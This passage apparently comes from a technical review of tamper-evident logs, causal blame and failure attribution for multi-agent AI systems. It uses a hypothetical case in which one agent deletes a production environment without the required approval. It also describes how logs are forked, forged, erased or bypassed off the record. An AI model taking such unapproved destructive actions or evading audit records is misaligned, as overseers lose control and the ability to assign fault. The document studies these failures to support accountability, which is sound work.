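If a forger changed only the text of entry 3, its hash would become 3e52, but entry 4 would still contain d07f, and anyone who checked the chain would see the mismatch. If the forger also recalculated entries 3 and 4, as in the last column, the chain would be consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original final hash, 68b3, could detect the change.

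Signatures make this kind of forgery harder. The log's owner signs each entry or batch with a private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. An intruder without the private key can recalculate the hashes but can't sign them. However, Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that anyone with the organisation's key could construct a different history that passes every check. In the billing case, the company that keeps the log holds the key and is a party to the dispute, so the vendor should not rely on its signature.

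The remedy is to send the latest hash to an outside party, which is called anchoring. If a timestamping service had received 68b3 at 14:10, the company could not later present a chain ending in a9c4 as the original. The service would not need to see the log entries.

Bindschaedler and colleagues anchor batches of 100 entries with a Merkle tree. For the four entries above, the software would hash entries 1 and 2 together, do the same for entries 3 and 4, and then hash the two results into a "root". To prove that entry 3 belonged to the batch, the company would show entry 3, the hash of entry 4 and the combined hash of entries 1 and 2. An investigator could recalculate the root from these without reading the other entries. For a batch of 100, seven hashes are enough. Each root is also combined with the previous one, so an investigator can tell if a batch is missing.

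They publish the roots on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. They concede that a timestamping service or a shared public log may be simpler and cheaper if the parties have agreed on one in advance. The blockchain is useful mainly when two companies get into a dispute before choosing a neutral record-keeper.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their design by tampering with a log of 10,000 entries at ten positions. The hash chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of them. It missed those at the final entry because there was no later entry to check it against. Deletions from the end of Nguyen and Husain's log also went unnoticed. This gap could matter a great deal because a destructive command may be the last thing an agent does before its system goes down. Adding Merkle batches closed the gap in the first test. Anchoring was necessary to expose a "fork",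 in which the log's owner keeps two internally consistent logs and shows a different one to each party.

### What a protected log cannot establish

None of these methods can restore an event the log never contained. If the engineer's login also worked from an ordinary terminal, a deletion made there would bypass the recorder and leave the chain unbroken. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly exclude completeness from their goals. They suggest that special hardware could one day prove that an unmodified gateway was running, which would make the gateway harder to bypass, but they haven't built this.

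A hash or signature also cannot show that a recorded statement was true. Entry 1 correctly records that the tool returned zero rows, but the database had timed out. The chain would preserve both that misleading result and the first worker's conclusion that the environment was corrupt. Any signed command record has the same limit, including the one in a system called Audita.

An intruder who controls the machine can add false entries and change any existing ones that the owner has not yet anchored. Signing an old log proves only that nobody has changed it since it was signed. An anchor also can't restore lost content. If the log had disappeared with the billing environment, a hash stored elsewhere would prove only that the log had once existed.

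### What the prototypes cost to run

A gateway between the model and its tools is a natural place to keep the log, because it can record each call before the call runs. Nian and colleagues report measurements for a gateway called Aegis (unrelated to a 2026 work of the same name), which some of them built. Aegis checks each call's arguments against the operator's policies, then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. It signs and hash-chains a record of the call and the decision. Over 1,000 consecutive calls, it delayed calls by 8.3 milliseconds at the median and 23.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile. Few users would notice this delay, since a model usually takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond.

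False alarms may be the larger drawback. The gateway blocked all 48 attacks in a test set, but it also wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At that rate, a million harmless calls would lead to about 12,000 needless interruptions. The gateway also records the session and the component that made the call, but not everyone further up the delegation chain.

Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder took a median of about 48 microseconds per event, compared with 20 for a plain text log. Each event took up 512 bytes instead of 272, so 100,000 events would need about 51 megabytes. Anchoring that many events in batches of 100 would cost an estimated $2.30 on a low-fee network and $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain. These figures come mostly from simulated events on one computer. A replay of five real coding runs, totaling 38 events, showed a similar pattern of overheads.

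The researchers also tested whether the extra fields made the log easier to search. In a simulated attack, a text search for policy checks returned 79 matches, only one of them relevant. A search of the structured fields returned only the relevant entry. The researchers chose both the failures and the queries, so the test shows that the fields work as intended but not how much time a real investigator would save.

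In Nguyen and Husain's system, all the checks on a request with one tool call took about 174 microseconds on a laptop, most of it spent verifying signatures. The share of simulated attacks that failed rose from 43% with no protection to 84% with all the blocking checks on, though some of those values are inferred rather than measured. For the 11 attacks tested at every stage, the share rose from 40% to 80%. The agents used old models such as GPT-4o-mini, and these percentages measure prevention, not how well anyone could trace an attack afterwards.

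The log was more useful for an attack that the checks could not sensibly block. The attack combined private data from two university offices in a single request, as some legitimate requests also do. The system let such requests through and flagged them in the log for someone to review.

The gateway's timing includes a network round trip and a content scan, while the other two cover local work, so the three are not directly comparable. All three are short compared with the time a model takes to respond. None of the three evaluations measured the cost of reviewing flagged calls or of storing a busy agent's full inputs and outputs for years.

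### How common the gaps are, and what survives without a log

Nian and colleagues offer only indirect evidence of how many agents lack this protection, from an automated scan of six well-known open-source agent projects. The scan produced 617 security findings, of which the scanner rated 269 as critical. Almost two-thirds concerned tools that accept the model's output without checking it.

These findings are at best a proxy for missing approvals and unsigned logs, because the scanner looked for insecure code. Using them this way assumes that a project which neglects basic security probably neglects its records too, which is plausible but untested. The total of 617 also should not be read as a count of confirmed faults, since only 134 findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When the researchers ran a later version on OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant, automatic sorting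 marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the scanner had flagged privileges that OpenClaw grants to its extensions on purpose.

Nian and colleagues also propose a method for when the logs are gone. As each agent writes, its software slightly shifts the choice of words in a hidden pattern that depends on a secret key. An auditor with the keys can later test each passage for these patterns and estimate which agent wrote it.

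In experiments with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens (words or parts of words) to the right agent. When the researchers removed all agent identifiers, correct attribution of agents fell to between 21.5% and 24.5%. Picking an agent at random would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Other methods scored 0% to 4.2%, which suggests that the measure is harder than a simple guess. Still, a method that is wrong about three times out of four would not settle a dispute.

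Even at its best, the method could help show which worker wrote "the environment is corrupt" in a surviving report, but not which command ran or whether anyone approved it. It also works only if someone installed it before the agents wrote the text. The researchers got all three sets of results from their own tools, and they acknowledge that independent replication would strengthen their case.

### Privacy, storage and speed

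Objections about speed are the easiest to answer, at least for the recording itself. Storage is harder because the small figures above are for compact test events, while an agent may read long documents and return long results. The usual solution is to record selectively, keeping full details for deletions and payments and less for harmless searches. This is reasonable, but the rules should determine which fields are kept, whatever their size, because dropping a field may make it impossible to tell from the log whether the agent followed a rule.

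Privacy is the most serious objection. A full record of the billing case would include customer data, the engineer's messages and perhaps passwords. Nian and colleagues reply that a company can redact, encrypt or hash the sensitive parts, but they admit that they have not established which of these methods leave enough detail for an audit.

Nguyen and Husain's log shows the difficulty. It stores a hash of each command's arguments instead of the arguments. An auditor could check the delete command against the log if the company still had a copy, but nobody could read the command from the log alone. Hashing also protects predictable text poorly, since a reader can hash likely arguments until one matches. The remaining fields still reveal which organisations deal with each other and how often.

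Encryption keeps more of the evidence. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event's content with its own key, so an operator can let an auditor read three events out of a thousand without exposing the rest. If a court orders the operator to hand over the key for a whole batch, every event in that batch becomes readable. To erase personal data, the operator can destroy the relevant keys and keep the hashes. Whether this satisfies European data protection law depends on the jurisdiction and on what can be learned from the remaining fields. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically but does not prescribe cryptographic protection.

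Encryption can also cause disputes over access to the log, because the operator holds the keys and does not have to release them just because the log is anchored. The vendor in the billing case might be able to prove that nobody had altered the company's log and still be unable to read the entry for the deletion. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore recommend that the parties agree beforehand on where to store the contents and when to disclose them.

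## What can be proved about blame from a record

If the company in the billing case hands over its encryption keys, the vendor can read every log entry and check that nobody has altered it. The two sides still have to work out from the signed messages who was at fault. Computer scientists have shown that fault can sometimes be proved from such a record, in a way that even a hostile party can check. But every such proof requires a definition of correct behaviour set beforehand, which is much harder to write for a language model than for a file server.

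### Signed logs, witnesses and a copy of the right program

*PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes a system for networks whose computers belong to organisations that may not trust each other. Each computer signs the messages it sends, returns signed receipts for those it receives, and records both sent and received messages in a hash-chained log. Several other computers act as its witnesses. From time to time, a witness fetches the log, runs the logged inputs through its own copy of the program the computer is supposed to be running, and compares the outputs with the logged ones. If they differ, the computer's own signatures prove that it did something the correct program would not have done.

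Say a server has 10 units of storage to lend, and it lends 5 to one client and 8 to another at the same time. Each client sees a normal reply, but a witness with the full log can see that the correct program would have made the second client wait. The server could try to keep a separate log for each client, but the clients pass the signed hashes they receive to the witnesses, who would find that no single log matches them all.

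The system makes two guarantees. First, if a faulty computer breaks the rules in a way that affects a correct one, the correct computers will eventually have proof against the faulty computer or an accomplice, or will permanently suspect one of the two because it does not answer. Second, they will never have proof against a correct computer, which can clear itself of suspicion by answering. The first guarantee fails if all of a faulty computer's witnesses are also faulty, but the second still holds.

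This checking cut the load that file servers could handle to about a third of the usual when each had two witnesses, because each server also had to replay the work of two others. The servers could put off the replay until a quiet period.

The proof covers only departures from the program. A faulty weather station can report a breeze as a gale, and a replay won't reveal the error because the false reading is an input. Likewise, a replay of the first worker in the billing case would take the empty table as an input. Haeberlen and colleagues also distinguish the letter of the law from its spirit. If a storage-sharing network lets its members contribute zero, a member who contributes nothing has followed the rules.

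A language model fits this scheme badly, mainly because nobody has a program that gives the right answer. Randomness is a smaller problem, since PeerReview logs the seed used to generate random numbers. A witness could run the same model on the same input with the same seed, but if the original produced the delete command, the copy would too, and the check would pass. A mismatch would suggest that the vendor had served a different model or that someone had changed the output, but neither result would show whether the deletion was a mistake.

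People can write down narrower obligations, such as "Get a second person's approval before deleting anything in production," and an auditor can check a log for breaches of them. But a breach may have made no difference to the outcome, so the auditor also needs a test for causation.

### What counts as a cause

Lawyers commonly use the "but-for" test, by which an act caused the harm if the harm would not have happened without it. This works well enough when a single delete command was the only possible cause, but it fails when a second cause would have produced the same harm. Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, give the example of two fires approaching a house. Fire A burns it down shortly before fire B would have. Since the house would have burned anyway, the but-for test implies that fire A did not cause the loss, which almost nobody would accept.

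Halpern and Pearl describe a situation with variables and equations. Let D₁ be 1 if the first agent sends its delete command and 0 if it doesn't, and define D₂ the same way for the second agent. Let L be 1 if the billing data is lost and 0 if it isn't. If either command is enough to lose the data, L = max(D₁, D₂). If both are necessary, perhaps because one removes a deletion lock and the other deletes the data, L = min(D₁, D₂). An investigator can then change one variable and work out what follows. Their central idea is that an event can be a cause even if the outcome didn't depend on it in the actual circumstances, as long as the outcome would depend on it in suitably altered circumstances. For example, when either command is enough and both were sent, the loss depends on D₁ if the investigator supposes that D₂ is 0.

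Deciding which alterations are suitable is difficult, and researchers have revised the answer several times. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) lets the investigator hold other variables at the values they actually had, but not change them. A set of events is then a cause if, with some other facts held fixed, changing the whole set would have prevented the outcome and changing only part of it would not. By this definition, when either of two delete commands was enough to produce the outcome, the cause is the pair, and each command is only part of it. Halpern knows of no convincing way to argue that any such definition is the right one, and aims only to show that his is useful.

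The result also depends on the choice of variables. Halpern and Pearl point out that one event can count as a cause of another in one model but not in a closely related model of the same events. They consider this a strength, because it makes people argue about which model better describes the world, as they already do in court. So in the billing case, the two sides could accept every log entry and still disagree about the cause.

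### Degrees of responsibility

*Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, replaces the yes-or-no question of whether an event caused an outcome with a score. An event's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on that event. An event that was not a cause scores 0.

| Situation | k | Degree for each | Total |
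|---|---|---|---|
| One command, necessary for the loss | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Two commands, both necessary | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Two commands, either one sufficient | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Three commands, any one sufficient | 2 | 1/3 | 1 |
| A candidate wins a vote 6–5 | 0 | 1 for each of the 6 | 6 |
| A candidate wins a vote 11–0 | 5 | 1/6 for each of the 11 | 1.83 |

These degrees are not shares of the damage, because they can total more than 1. If two commands were both necessary, each has degree 1, and an insurer who multiplied the loss by each party's degree would collect it twice. The degrees also ignore the size of a contribution. If one person dumps 900 pounds of rubbish on a porch that can bear 999 pounds, and another dumps 100, the porch collapses and both get the same degree. Chockler and Halpern give that degree as 1/2, but this is apparently a slip. Neither load alone would have broken the porch,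 so each person's degree should be 1. They suggest that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name.

Courts do not necessarily follow such scores when they award damages. If two people broke a $100 bottle and one of them had no money, the owner could recover the full $100 from the other under joint and several liability, a standard principle in American law.

A Shapley value, from game theory, divides a total into shares by averaging what each party adds over all the orders in which the parties could join. *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (2021) compares this approach with degrees of responsibility in an example where players 1 and 3 are responsible together, and so are players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of 1/2, even though player 3 belongs to both groups. A Shapley-style value takes every group into account, but it only measures players relative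 to each other, while degrees can be compared across models.

The degree of responsibility also doesn't reflect what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate degree of blame, which is a person's expected responsibility across the situations they considered possible before acting, weighted by the probability of each. Suppose one rifle in a firing squad of ten has live bullets, and none of the marksmen knows which. The marksman with that rifle has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but all ten have a degree of blame of 1/10.

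The engineer in the billing case could likewise have responsibility of 1 and blame close to 0, because the engineer had no reason to think that a request about a report would delete servers. The vendor's lawyer would reply that anyone who lends out an administrator's login should know the risk. Chockler and Halpern accept that blame may be calculated from what a person should have known, so the two sides could also argue over what the engineer should have known.

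According to Chockler's *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond* (2016), degrees of responsibility qualitatively match how people allocate responsibility. That is some reason to use them, though it doesn't show that people would accept a particular number.

### Commands that came too late and halts that never came

Suppose a scheduled clean-up script also sent a command to delete the billing environment, two seconds after the second worker did, and found nothing left to delete. In a model with only the two commands and the loss, the worker and the script are interchangeable, and each gets a score of 1/2. To tell them apart, the investigator has to add variables for whether each command removed anything.

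The script's command removed nothing. If the investigator holds that fact fixed and supposes the worker's command was never issued, the servers would still exist, so the worker's command was a cause. The loss does not depend on the script's command, whatever facts the investigator holds fixed, so that command was not a cause. This is another reason to log what each command changed.

The worker's exact score is less clear. Chockler and Halpern analyze a case with the same structure, in which two children throw rocks at a bottle. They get a score of 1 because their hypothetical leaves every other fact as it was. But that hypothetical is strange. In the billing version, the worker sends no command, the script does send one, and the servers somehow survive. If the investigator rules that out and supposes instead that the script sent nothing, one other fact has changed and the worker's score is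 1/2.

Omissions raise a different problem. Suppose a monitoring agent was supposed to halt any unapproved deletion and did nothing. The loss required both the delete command and the absence of a halt, so each scores 1. But neither the chief executive nor anyone else who could have halted the deletion did so, and the equations treat all these absences alike. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, concludes that causality must involve more than the equations, and adds a theory of defaults, or what one would normally expect to happen. A company can supply some of these expectations by registering duties, so that a missing halt counts only if somebody was obliged to issue it.

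### How Audita reaches a verdict

*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) combines signed records, actual causation and registered duties in a system for teams of agents and the robots they control. Each message carries its author's signature, a list of the earlier messages it acts on, and a statement of the effect it should have. If the second worker's delete command cites the first worker's diagnosis, the investigator doesn't have to infer the connection from the order of events. The citation is still the agent's own account of why it acted, but the system tests it later.

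After an incident, someone states the outcome to investigate, such as "The billing service was down at 14:10." The software traces the citations back from that outcome and collects every verified message it finds. It then checks whether each command's stated effect happened and contributed to the outcome. The clean-up script's late command would fail this check, so the software would remove it and add a note clearing it. The worker's command would then score 1 because no other candidate remained.

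Audita grades the remaining messages using Halpern's 2015 definition. The grade is

ρ = 1/(|X| + |W|)

where X is a minimal set of messages whose removal would have prevented the outcome, and W is the set of facts held fixed. When two commands were each sufficient, X contains both, W is empty and each scores 1/2, as before. Each party receives the highest grade of any cause that includes one of its messages, so an agent can't lower its score by splitting a command into several smaller ones.

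The software replays the episode without a suspected cause, and reports that cause only if the outcome becomes less likely by a margin chosen in advance.

The verdict has the four parts of a negligence claim: duty, breach, causation and harm. A party is culpable only if it breached a duty and was a cause of the harm. The table gives an invented verdict for the billing case, assuming that each party's message was necessary for the deletion.

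| Party | Registered duty | Breach on the record | Degree | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | None | None | 1 | Involved |
| Orchestrator | None | None | 1 | Involved |
| Database tool | Report a timeout as an error | None visible | 1 | Involved |
| First worker | Query the database before giving a diagnosis | None | 1 | Involved |
| Second worker | Get approval before deleting | Deleted without approval | 1 | Culpable |

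The database tool broke its duty, but the check uses only the record, which contains just a normal-looking result of zero rows. If the database server had also logged the timeout, the tool would be culpable too.

Du and Chen prove that, in the kind of model they use, a party counts as a cause exactly when it would under a test from tort law. Under that test, a cause is a necessary part of a set of actual conditions that together were sufficient for the harm. They intend the verdict to inform courts and insurers, but say it does not apportion legal liability.

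### What the theorems guarantee

Adding forged messages to the record has no effect, because the analysis excludes messages that fail verification. Erasing messages can change the result. Suppose two delete commands were each sufficient, and somebody erases one of them from the sealed record. The other agent's degree was 1/2, but the remaining evidence would also fit that agent having acted alone, so Audita reports a range from 1/2 to 1. Du and Chen prove that erasing messages never raises the lower end of the range for a party whose own messages all verify. They also prove that a guilty party can't quietly clear itself by erasing evidence, because the upper end of its range never falls below its original degree and the missing entries stay on a list with their authors' names.

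An insider with a valid key can do more harm without altering the record. Suppose agent B follows this policy: "If agent A has sent its usual report, delete the environment and cite the report. Otherwise, do nothing." A's harmless report is then an actual cause of the loss, with a degree of 1, and a replay will confirm it. Better logging can't prevent this, because the log is already accurate.

Du and Chen's main theorem is that Audita never finds a party culpable if that party's recorded conduct met its registered duties, whatever anyone else does, signs or deletes. In this example, A would be involved but not culpable. As Du and Chen acknowledge, the theorem holds because they made a party's own breach a condition of culpability. It is still useful, because each party knows in advance what it has to do to avoid being found culpable.

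More can be proved about blame when each party has also registered a reference policy, a standard for how it should behave, such as the vendor's own agent with a clean prompt. Audita can then identify which of B's departures from its reference policy made A's report decisive, and grade B for them.

All this protection depends on the quality of the duties registered for each agent. If nobody had registered any for an agent, Audita could never find it culpable. PeerReview has the same gap between the rules as written and their purpose.

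### Why honest errors escape

Du and Chen prove that where honest errors exist, a company cannot write duties thorough enough to catch every harmful mistake. They call a standard sound if it passes all conduct that met its duties, and complete if it flags every wrong output that caused the harm. Suppose an agent follows every rule, reasons consistently and still produces a wrong answer that causes harm. A sound standard has to pass this agent and a complete one has to flag it, so no standard that relies only on the record can be both.

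The second half of the theorem explains why better rules won't help. A standard that flagged every wrong answer and passed every right one would be a way to check answers, and an operator who had it could have used it before the agent acted.

The first worker's diagnosis was an honest error of this kind, wrong but reasonable given an empty table. Under a negligence standard the worker is not culpable, and Du and Chen think this is correct. A customer who lost a day's billing might prefer a strict standard, under which whoever supplied the wrong answer pays. To apply that standard, an investigator needs to use evidence from outside the record to establish that the answer was wrong.

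### How Audita performed

In their first experiment, Du and Chen used a team of agents that solved maths word problems. It had a planner, three solvers, an aggregator that combined the solvers' answers, and a verifier. They planted faults and compared ways of attributing the resulting failures. By their definitions, a solver and the aggregator were jointly responsible in 138 of 145 failures, because the aggregator had a duty that would have prevented the harm if fulfilled.

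Responsibility error is the distance between the degrees of responsibility a method assigns and the true ones. A language-model judge, which reads the log and names a culprit, had an error of 0.589. Audita's error was 0.170 when it was given the correct answers and 0.159 when it was not. The answers didn't help because the ground truth treats honest errors as blameless, while the version with the answers sometimes counted them as breaches. A method based on Shapley values had an error of 0.223, but when the team of agents ran on the weakest of three models, the Shapley method beat Audita by 0.041 to 0.111.

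The second experiment used CulpaBench, a set of simulated robot incidents that Du and Chen based on 42 public accident records. Audita made no errors on any of the five main structures, which included two sufficient commands, an overtaken command and a missing halt. It also assigned no blame in 300 accidents that no party had caused. The judges named a culprit in every run on these accidents, even though the prompt offered "NONE" as an answer.

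That result is a good reason to distrust such judges, because it doesn't depend on any disputed theory of causation. But the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model well behind the strongest ones of late 2026, and a newer model might answer "NONE" more often.

Audita's perfect scores are weaker evidence. The ground truth came from a separate program that shared no code with Audita but implemented the same Chockler–Halpern definitions and the same approach to duties. The agreement shows that Audita computes what its designers intended, but it is little evidence that their account of blame is right. A judge that can name only one party also necessarily loses points whenever two parties are responsible under that account.

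The benchmark is also only partly based on real accidents. None of the 42 records involved two causes that were each sufficient on its own, so Du and Chen took that structure from writing on law and causation. They tested the full system only in simulation and on maths problems, and they did not ask people with a stake in an incident whether they would accept the verdict.

The attack tests are more persuasive on the narrower question of tampering. Forged entries in an unsigned copy of the log framed an innocent party in all 450 trials, but the same forgeries had no effect when the record was signed. In 600 incidents where an insider tried to frame a compliant party, the victim's degree of responsibility rose to 1 every time, but Audita never classified the victim as culpable.

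### How much depends on the duties

Much of Audita's advantage comes from registering duties. When Du and Chen removed that stage, the error on the maths problems rose to 0.408. On CulpaBench the average error rose to 0.367, slightly worse than the best judges' 0.303.

Du and Chen also kept the causal facts fixed and changed only the standard of duty. The causal grades stayed the same, but findings of culpability flipped in 69.8% of cases. They conclude that every verdict should be reported with the standard of duty used to reach it.

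For the billing case, this suggests that a good record could change what the dispute is about without ending it. The second worker is culpable if the registered rule was that deletions need a second approver, but nobody is if the rule was that agents may rebuild any environment they have diagnosed as corrupt. The company and the vendor could agree on every message and every causal grade and still argue about which rule applied. They would have less room to argue if both had signed the same list of duties before the outage, when neither knew which side a rule would favour.

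### Hosted models, side channels and borrowed keys

The guarantees hold only if investigators can replay the episode exactly, all influence between the parties passes through the recorded channel, and nobody steals a signing key. All three conditions are harder to meet with commercial agents.

Exact replay requires fixed model weights, fixed random seeds and a server that runs one replay at a time and nothing else, because processing several requests together can slightly change the arithmetic. A customer who uses a vendor's hosted model can control little of this, and the vendor may have replaced the model before anyone investigates.

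Audita then falls back on statistics. It replays the episode n times as it happened and n times with the suspected cause removed. It reports the cause only if the harm is less frequent without it by at least δ + 2ε, where δ is the chosen margin and ε allows for chance:

ε = √(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here α is the accepted risk of reporting a false cause. With α at 5% and 20 replays of each version, 2ε is about 0.66, so removing the cause would have to lower the frequency of the harm by at least 66 percentage points. With 220 replays of each, the minimum drop is 20 points.

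This is a serious limitation for agents that behave differently from run to run. Suppose the second worker would delete the environment in only one run out of 50. Removing a message could then lower that frequency by at most two percentage points, and even with δ set to zero, Audita would need about 22,000 replays of each version to detect the change. In practice it would probably report no cause. Du and Chen designed it to miss causes rather than report false ones, but a missed cause leaves the dispute between the two sides unresolved.

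Audita's advantage over the judges disappears if nobody can rerun the episode. On Who&When, a benchmark of fixed logs, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent in 40.8% of cases, compared with 41.3% to 51.1% for the judges. Computing time also limits Audita, since it roughly doubles with each additional candidate cause. Audita took about one second for 8 candidates and 62 seconds for 14, so at that rate 30 candidates would take about 47 days.

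Agents can easily bypass the recorded channel, often by accident. If the first worker had saved its diagnosis in a shared file and the second had read it without citing it, the diagnosis would be missing from the analysis. Du and Chen tested this by moving 31% of the coordination in their simulation off the record. This hid 0.157 of the responsibility, although Audita never assigned anyone too much. A finding that clears a party therefore holds only for recorded influence.

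Finally, a signature identifies an agent only if nobody else can use its key. In the billing case, the agents ran on the company's servers, and their keys would probably be there too. The vendor could argue that a company employee, or another agent with access to those servers, had signed the delete command, and the company could not disprove this from the signature alone. If the vendor kept the keys on its own systems instead, the company could make the same argument about the vendor.

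## Experiments on finding the faulty step from a log

Audita needs duties registered in advance and an agent that investigators can rerun. Often neither exists, and the investigator has only a log. Failure attribution then means reading the trace of a failed run and naming the responsible agent and the decisive step. Three experts took about 84 hours to label 184 failures for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), so researchers have tested whether language models can do the job. Some of these tests also help with log design, because a researcher can delete a field from every log and measure how far accuracy falls.

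### What counts as the decisive step

Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, Who&When, treats a mistake as decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. When several mistakes qualify, the answer is the earliest:

t* = min { t : Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τₜ) = 0 }

Here τ is the recorded run, τₜ is the same run with the mistake at step t corrected, and Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. The definition also assumes that the steps after the correction go right, which tends to favour early mistakes.

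*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks instead for the earliest point at which failure became inevitable. If another component was supposed to catch a mistake, the blame falls on the step where that component let it through. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) looks for the first decision that was wrong on the evidence the agent had at the time and led away from a solution, even if the agent could still recover.

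These definitions could give three different answers in the billing case. Under Zhang and colleagues' definition, the answer is the first worker's diagnosis, since a correct one would have prevented the deletion. Under Chen and colleagues' definition, it is the orchestrator if its job included checking diagnoses. Under Rahman and colleagues' definition, the diagnosis may not be a mistake, because an empty table supported it, so the answer could be the second worker's unapproved deletion. Because that definition counts only the agent's thoughts and actions as possible mistakes, it also excludes the database tool's failure to report its own timeout.

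### Scores since 2025

The 184 failures in Who&When come from 127 systems of cooperating agents that tried to answer questions by searching the web, reading files and running code. An algorithm assembled most of these systems, and their logs have at most ten steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of agents, and have up to 130 steps.

Zhang and colleagues tested three ways of using GPT-4o to find the mistake in a log. The model read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it reported a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the log contained the mistake. Reading the whole log named the right agent most often, with an average accuracy of 53.5%. Reading one step at a time named the right step most often, but only 14.2% of the time. On the short logs, a model that read everything at once picked the right step less often than a random guess would. On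 the longest logs, all three methods found almost no decisive steps.

Newer models do much better with simple prompts. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent ones, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Opus 5. Other researchers have built more elaborate methods, such as CHIEF, which is designed to turn a log into a graph of causes (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs*). The table gives accuracy in per cent.

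| Method | Agent, short logs | Agent, long logs | Step, short logs | Step, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
| Best of the three GPT-4o methods, Zhang and colleagues | 52.7 | 54.3 | 20.4 | 7.9 |
| Best of five 2026 models, Zheng and colleagues | 66.7 | 82.1 | 52.4 | 39.3 |
| CHIEF, Wang and colleagues | 76.8 | 77.6 | 52.0 | 29.3 |

The last two rows are not strictly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages differ in steps of about 1.6 and 3.6 points, which implies that they tested only about 63 short logs and 28 long ones, so a single long log could change the order of two models. CHIEF has the advantage of retrieving worked solutions from the two collections of questions that Who&When also draws on, so it might do worse on unfamiliar tasks.

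Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Defa*, report what is probably the best step accuracy on all 184 logs. Their method, DeFA, found the faulty step in 52.7% of the logs and the right agent in 72.3%, but it found the step in only 17.2% of logs with 33 steps or more.

### Taking fields out of the log

Chen and colleagues ran the experiment most relevant to log design. Their benchmark, TraceElephant, contains 220 failed runs of three agent systems on general research and software repair tasks. For each step, it records the agent's output, any tool activity, and the full input the agent received, including its instructions and earlier messages. For each run, it also records which agents took part, their prompts and tools, and the code that connected them.

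They then removed some of these fields and asked a language model to find the fault. The model could search the log and look up individual steps.

| What the log contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| No configuration | 0.57 | 0.23 |
| No inputs | 0.56 | 0.19 |
| Neither configuration nor inputs | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The failures, labels and method stayed the same, so the missing fields account for the difference. When the model read the whole log at once, accuracy fell by similar amounts, from 0.62 to 0.51 for identifying the agent at fault and from 0.28 to 0.16 for identifying the faulty step.

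Chen and colleagues report that full traces improve accuracy "by up to 76%". This is the relative gain in finding the faulty step, where accuracy rose from 0.17 to 0.30, or 13 percentage points. The relative gain in finding the faulty agent was only 22%, so they concluded that finding the step is more sensitive to missing information. But the absolute gain for the agent was 12 points, almost the same. Over the whole benchmark, the model correctly identified about 26 more agents and 29 more steps with complete logs.

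Inputs matter because a list of outputs shows the order of events but not what each agent knew. In the billing case, such a list would show the second worker's delete command but not whether the worker's instructions had included the rule about approval. If they had, the worker and its vendor would be suspect. If they had not, whoever wrote the instructions would be. Chen and colleagues also examined Who&When, which records only outputs, and judged that a developer could not reliably attribute at least 21% of its failures from those logs.

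Companies that kept OpenTelemetry's defaults, which leave out both inputs and outputs, may find after an outage that their logs contain even less information than those in the bottom row of the table.

Replay improved accuracy only slightly when Chen and colleagues let the model rerun the system from a suspected step to test what would have happened otherwise. Step accuracy rose from 30.3% to 33.3%, which means the model found the faulty step in about seven more failures. Agent accuracy rose from 65.9% to 66.7%. They replayed single steps, and agents vary from run to run, so more thorough replay might help more. It would also require the company to keep a working copy of the whole system.

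Early mistakes were hard to find even with complete logs. The model found Magentic-One's decisive step 52% of the time when it fell in the last third of a run, but only 8% of the time when it fell in the first third. A wrong assumption at the start may cause no visible trouble until much later, as happened with the first worker's diagnosis.

The experiment supports recording inputs and configuration, but it did not test approvals, delegation chains or explicit error messages. The models it used, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the strongest ones of late 2026. Those stronger models might need the extra fields less or make better use of them.

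### Recording which step relied on which

A log can contain every input without showing which earlier result an agent used. DeFA tries to recover these links. It first matches the two parts of each formal exchange, such as a tool request and its result. A language model then marks where later steps used earlier content, lists suspicious steps, and traces how each error spread. Finally, the model picks the step whose correction would most plausibly have made the run succeed.

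Deng and colleagues give the example of a question about how many films two rankings had in common. One agent retrieved a table at step 12, another compared the rankings at step 16, and the system gave the wrong answer, five, at step 19. The table was correct and had *Demon Slayer* in tenth place, but the second agent overlooked it and counted the next film down, *Wonder Woman 1984*, in the top ten. DeFA followed the links back from the answer and located the fault at step 16, where the agent had received correct information but made a wrong comparison.

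To measure what the links contributed, Deng and colleagues removed them from the final decision and kept the candidate steps and text the same. Step accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. The links were a model's guesses, so a log that recorded them as they happened might help more, though Deng and colleagues did not compare the two. If recorded links do help more, that would support Agent Flight Recorder's field for the documents and results behind each step, and the citations that Audita requires.

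Blame can remain uncertain even when the links are clear. In one log that Wang and colleagues examined, the orchestrator had noted that a place must be within a five-minute walk, but the web-browsing agent did not follow this limit. They say it is unclear whether the orchestrator failed to pass the limit on or the browsing agent neglected it.

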